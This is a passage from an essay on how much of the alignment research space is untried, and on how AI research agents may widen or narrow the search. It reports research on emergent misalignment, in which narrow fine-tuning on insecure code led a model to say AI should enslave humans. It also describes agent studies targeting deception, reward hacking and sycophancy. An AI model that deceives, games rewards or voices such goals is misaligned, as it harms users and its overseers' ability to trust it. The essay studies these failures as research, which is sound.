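Age has a similarly mixed effect. An older field has had more time to try things, and when the options are fixed, like the genes in a genome, researchers gradually cover more of them. But early choices about what to study can last for decades, as they did with the genes that researchers had reported on by 1991.

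Biologists already had something close to a live database of who works on what, since anyone could look up a gene and count the papers about it, but they mostly kept studying the same genes. Interest in a neglected gene grew more when someone linked it to a disease or sold a good chemical for studying it. In alignment, an early result showing that a neglected direction matters, or a tool that makes it quick to try, might draw more researchers to it than a list of neglected directions would.

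## How new models and AI research agents change the estimate

New AI models make some alignment research directions possible and others pointless, and AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks, have begun to do research themselves. Both changes make estimates based on headcount less reliable, because those estimates assume that the set of possible directions stays the same and that people do the searching.

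### Turnover in the idea space

Suppose the idea space always holds *K* directions, but each year a share δ of them becomes obsolete and the same number of new ones opens up. Researchers make *n* tries a year, spread at random. Coverage *c* then rises by (*n*/*K*)(1 − *c*) a year as they reach untried directions, and falls by δ*c* as directions they have tried drop out. It settles where the two are equal:

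*c* = (*n*/*K*) / (*n*/*K* + δ)

At two researcher-years per try, 620 people make 310 tries a year. The table shows where their coverage would settle.

| Directions replaced each year (δ) | Coverage of 1,000 directions | Coverage of 10,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 24% |
| 30% | 51% | 9% |
| 50% | 38% | 6% |

With 1,000 directions and 30% turnover, a new field of constant size would reach 90% of its final coverage in under four years, and another 20 years of the same work would add very little. In a space like this, a field's size still helps predict how much remains untried, but its youth soon stops being useful for that prediction.

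Nobody has measured δ for alignment, and it probably varies a great deal between areas. For example, a test for scheming may need redoing with every generation of models, but a theorem about rational agents remains true when models change.

### Emergent misalignment

When a cheap experiment turns out to be important, people may have overlooked it, or it may have only just become possible. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, is a useful case. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, compared with none of the original model's answers.

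Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code when the users in the examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens (word fragments) to train GPT-4o, so training on 6,000 examples of about 300 tokens each would have cost around $45. The researchers' time and the comparison experiments would have cost far more.

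Someone could have run the experiment earlier, but not many years earlier. OpenAI had let customers fine-tune GPT-4o since August 2024, six months before the paper came out, and GPT-3.5 Turbo since August 2023. Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an earlier team might have seen signs of it 18 months sooner. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters by training them on other kinds of harmful advice. This makes it less likely that researchers had to wait for a more powerful model.

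Other researchers had already come close to finding emergent misalignment. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and that it then complied with many harmful requests. They wanted to know whether training could remove a model's refusals, so they measured refusals. To find emergent misalignment, someone had to choose training data about one subject and then ask the model harmless questions about others.

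So this question looks more overlooked than newly answerable, but the field overlooked it for 18 months at most. Turner and colleagues mention that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Researchers who tried the most promising-looking directions first would therefore have been slow to reach it.

The case shows that a cheap, valuable and unexpected experiment was available in 2024. It can't show how many others there were, because people remember the cheap experiments that worked without counting those that found nothing.

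Although the field was slow to ask this question, researchers pursued it quickly and easily afterwards. By June 2025, four months after the original paper, Turner and colleagues had reproduced the effect in much smaller models, and researchers at OpenAI had linked it to internal features that resemble a misaligned persona.

### Agents against experienced researchers

AI agents could find such experiments sooner if they can test many ideas with little compute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten failures that already have benchmarks, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, deferring to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tested them. Each method got about 30 minutes of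 training on one chip, and the agents could read one another's results.

A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 20%, and a method that closed none of the gap on at least one benchmark would get zero. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

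For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods per failure, compared with about four human ideas. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities.

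The agents could have won all seven contests simply because they tried more methods. If 150 agent methods and four human ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of the 154 would be an agent's 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven 83% of the time. The agents learned from their earlier attempts, so their methods weren't independent draws, but the calculation shows that the victory is weak evidence about the quality of a single idea. The victory does show that better methods were available than experienced people could propose in a day without testing anything.

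Cost is the more important difference. Five agents working for the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960 in AI time, not counting the chips for training. One human idea could cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which happens to be almost exactly the number of serious tries that the dedicated safety organisations could have made by 2025 at two researcher-years each. But the agents covered far fewer directions. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some answers over others. If each failure had three distinct approaches, the methods would amount to about 30 directions.

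The agents' scores kept rising even as their methods became slightly less diverse. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they did. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But agents in all the runs read the same literature, and they could drop the researcher's idea after a fair try.

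In two further runs, an AI judge blocked any method that wasn't novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas had averaged 36 and 41, so they had stayed about as close to the existing literature as the unrestricted agents.

On the benchmarks, the more novel methods did as well as the usual ones or better. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse. One success in two attempts is weak evidence, but it suggests there was a good approach that both people and agents tend not to think of.

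Agents can also work on models close to the leading ones. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for that kind of test, which covered only the ten failures, so the released model may be further ahead in other respects.

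### Judging which ideas to try

Agents need little judgement when each attempt takes half an hour and produces a score. In most alignment directions, attempts take longer and don't produce a score, so someone has to decide in advance which directions are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models make such choices, using 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

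Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs, luck alone could easily produce a score anywhere from 40% to 60%. None of the other leading models in the study did clearly better than chance, and the weakest scored about 41%.

Part of the trouble is that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. Baig and colleagues generated the proposals by giving an AI model questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Researchers and models were both told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. According to the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. It must therefore have got most of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same question, wrong.

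A commenter on the post objected that the human figure came from people who had discussed the proposals in pairs, while the models worked alone. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

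The researchers' disagreements are better evidence about the field's past choices than the models' scores are. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only in the roughly one-fifth of comparisons where the first researcher felt strongly confident.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well people judge alignment ideas, on which the share of good directions left untried depends. If two researchers' scores have a correlation of *r*, they will prefer the same proposal with probability

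1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation *r* of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. If each score is the proposal's true value plus an independent error, the correlation between a score and the true value is the square root of *r*, or about 0.3. Because the sample is small, the data is consistent with any value of this second correlation from zero to 0.5.

In the earlier example, a field has 1,000 directions, of which 100 are good, and tries the 100 that look best. At a correlation of 0.3, it would find about 22 good ones and leave 78. The most promising untried direction would have a 17% chance of being good, so finding a good one would take about six serious tries.

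The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The 53% comes from proposals written for the same question. These are probably more alike than a field's whole range of options, and bigger differences would be easier to see. But researchers who share a mistaken assumption will agree without being right. Strongly confident judgements after discussion imply a correlation of about 0.7, so a field that relied on such judgements would choose much better.

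Models also tend to overrate research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on proposals with those of experts. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified only 5% of the proposals that the experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt raised this to 56%, but the model also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A field that screened ideas with such a model would either let nearly everything through or reject many good directions.

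Checking finished work can be just as hard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Researchers could then abandon a good direction because they wrongly believe it has failed, or pursue a bad one because it seems to have worked. The number of directions with a write-up would grow much faster than the number anyone had properly tested.

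### What mathematics shows about an old field

Mathematics is far older and larger than alignment, so it is a good place to see what a sudden increase in search can find. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The 372 problems are about 9% of that total.

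After centuries of work by a large profession, there were evidently still many open problems that a new kind of searcher could make progress on. But a problem can stay open because it is hard or because few people have spent time on it, and we can't tell from the total how much each reason matters. Suppose half of the 4,000 problems had received little attention. The total would be about the same whether the model made progress on 9% of each half, or on 17% of the neglected problems and fewer than 2% of the well-studied ones.

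In the first case, the results would mostly be evidence of neglect, and mathematicians might have solved many of the problems themselves if they had tried. In the second, the results would mostly show what a stronger solver can do. Telling the two cases apart would require counting the earlier serious attempts at each problem, which is difficult because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. Neglect can't fully explain AI's recent success in mathematics, since AI has also solved some very famous problems that generations of specialists had worked on.

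Solving a problem with a single prompt also doesn't show that the problem was easy. A model trained on most of the literature can combine results from distant specialities in one attempt, while a person might need years of study to do the same. Either way, despite its age and size, mathematics still had hundreds of open problems that a new method could advance.

The comparison with alignment has limits. Somebody had already stated each of the 4,000 problems and thought it worth solving, so the model didn't have to find a direction. People and other programs can also check a proof. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them. Fast, reliable checking makes it worthwhile to attempt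 thousands of problems even if nine in ten attempts fail.

Like mathematical problems, each of the ten failures in the study by Chen and colleagues comes with a question and a score. An agent could have run the emergent misalignment experiment in an afternoon once someone had asked whether training on insecure code changes how a model answers unrelated questions. But that question was not on any list, and a benchmark for insecure code would not have revealed the answer.

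AI research agents are likely to work through stated, measurable problems first, including ones the field has neglected for years. If they do, more and more of the remaining good directions will be ones that nobody has put into words or that have no agreed test. The number of researchers or agents is also least useful for estimating how much serious searching has taken place for these directions.

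### Whether agents widen the search

A thousand copies of one model could repeat the same few ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, or about 200, were not duplicates. If all the ideas available to that system had been equally likely, the coverage formula would put their total at about 200 too, and another 4,000 attempts would have added almost nothing.

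Newer evidence suggests that much depends on how people organise the agents. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature published by the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. For one model in one area, the automation of research, they also counted the tasks and methods in equal numbers of proposals and papers.

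| Source | Different tasks | Different methods | Different pairs of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers from 2026 | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents who knew only the research area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents who also saw which topics were popular | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with an assigned topic who could read earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

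When the agents chose their own topics, they worked on fewer than a fifth as many tasks as people did. Showing them which topics were crowded hardly helped them spread out, much as a complete list of human genes did little to get biologists to study a wider range of genes. Assigning topics helped a great deal, and agents that could also see earlier proposals produced more combinations of task and method than the human papers contained.

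Many of these combinations differed from the human ones. The most varied group of agents covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people used, but only about half of the combinations in the human papers, weighted by how often people used each one. Across all the models and areas, the proposals matched the specific ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised this figure only slightly.

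Agents may therefore be exploring ideas that people don't, but Zhong and colleagues think that AI proposals with no human counterpart are mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. In their study, 11 reviewers rated 192 documents without knowing which came from people. On a scale of 0 to 100 for expected success, AI proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47, AI proposals that resembled a human paper averaged 54, and human papers with no AI counterpart averaged 72.

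The comparison with human papers puts the AI proposals at a disadvantage, because the ideas in those papers had usually held up in experiments, while the proposals were still untested. Reviewers also recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written. AI proposals with a human counterpart received almost the same overall rating as those without one (39 and 38). A lower average doesn't rule out good directions among the proposals, especially since reviewers of research proposals agree so little with one another. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026.

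Agents that communicate can also converge later on. Asaria and colleagues set up a simulated research community of about 10,000 agents and asked it to improve the first stage of training language models, without suggesting a method. Its labs read the literature, and most of the work came to focus on one technique, which builds a large model out of a smaller trained one. One lab reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power, though not all the other labs have confirmed that the technique saves computing power overall. Concentrating on it may have been sensible, but the community explored far fewer directions than it had agents.

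Designers can counteract this. The community includes agents assigned to avoid approaches others have taken, and it holds conferences only at intervals, so that one early result doesn't immediately redirect all the agents. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) gave agents different specialities and attitudes to risk, then let them explore data from three groups of cancer patients without a set question. The agents rediscovered known causes of cancer and proposed new treatment targets, which still need laboratory tests.

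Agents also leave much better records than people. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing the result, and couldn't revise it afterwards. In the simulated community, the system saves each agent's written reasons for declining to pursue a topic. Statisticians could use logs like these to estimate how many directions a search has missed. At first, the estimate would cover only the ideas that one kind of agent tends to have. If people logged their attempts in the same way, the overlap between the two records would help show how many directions both had missed.
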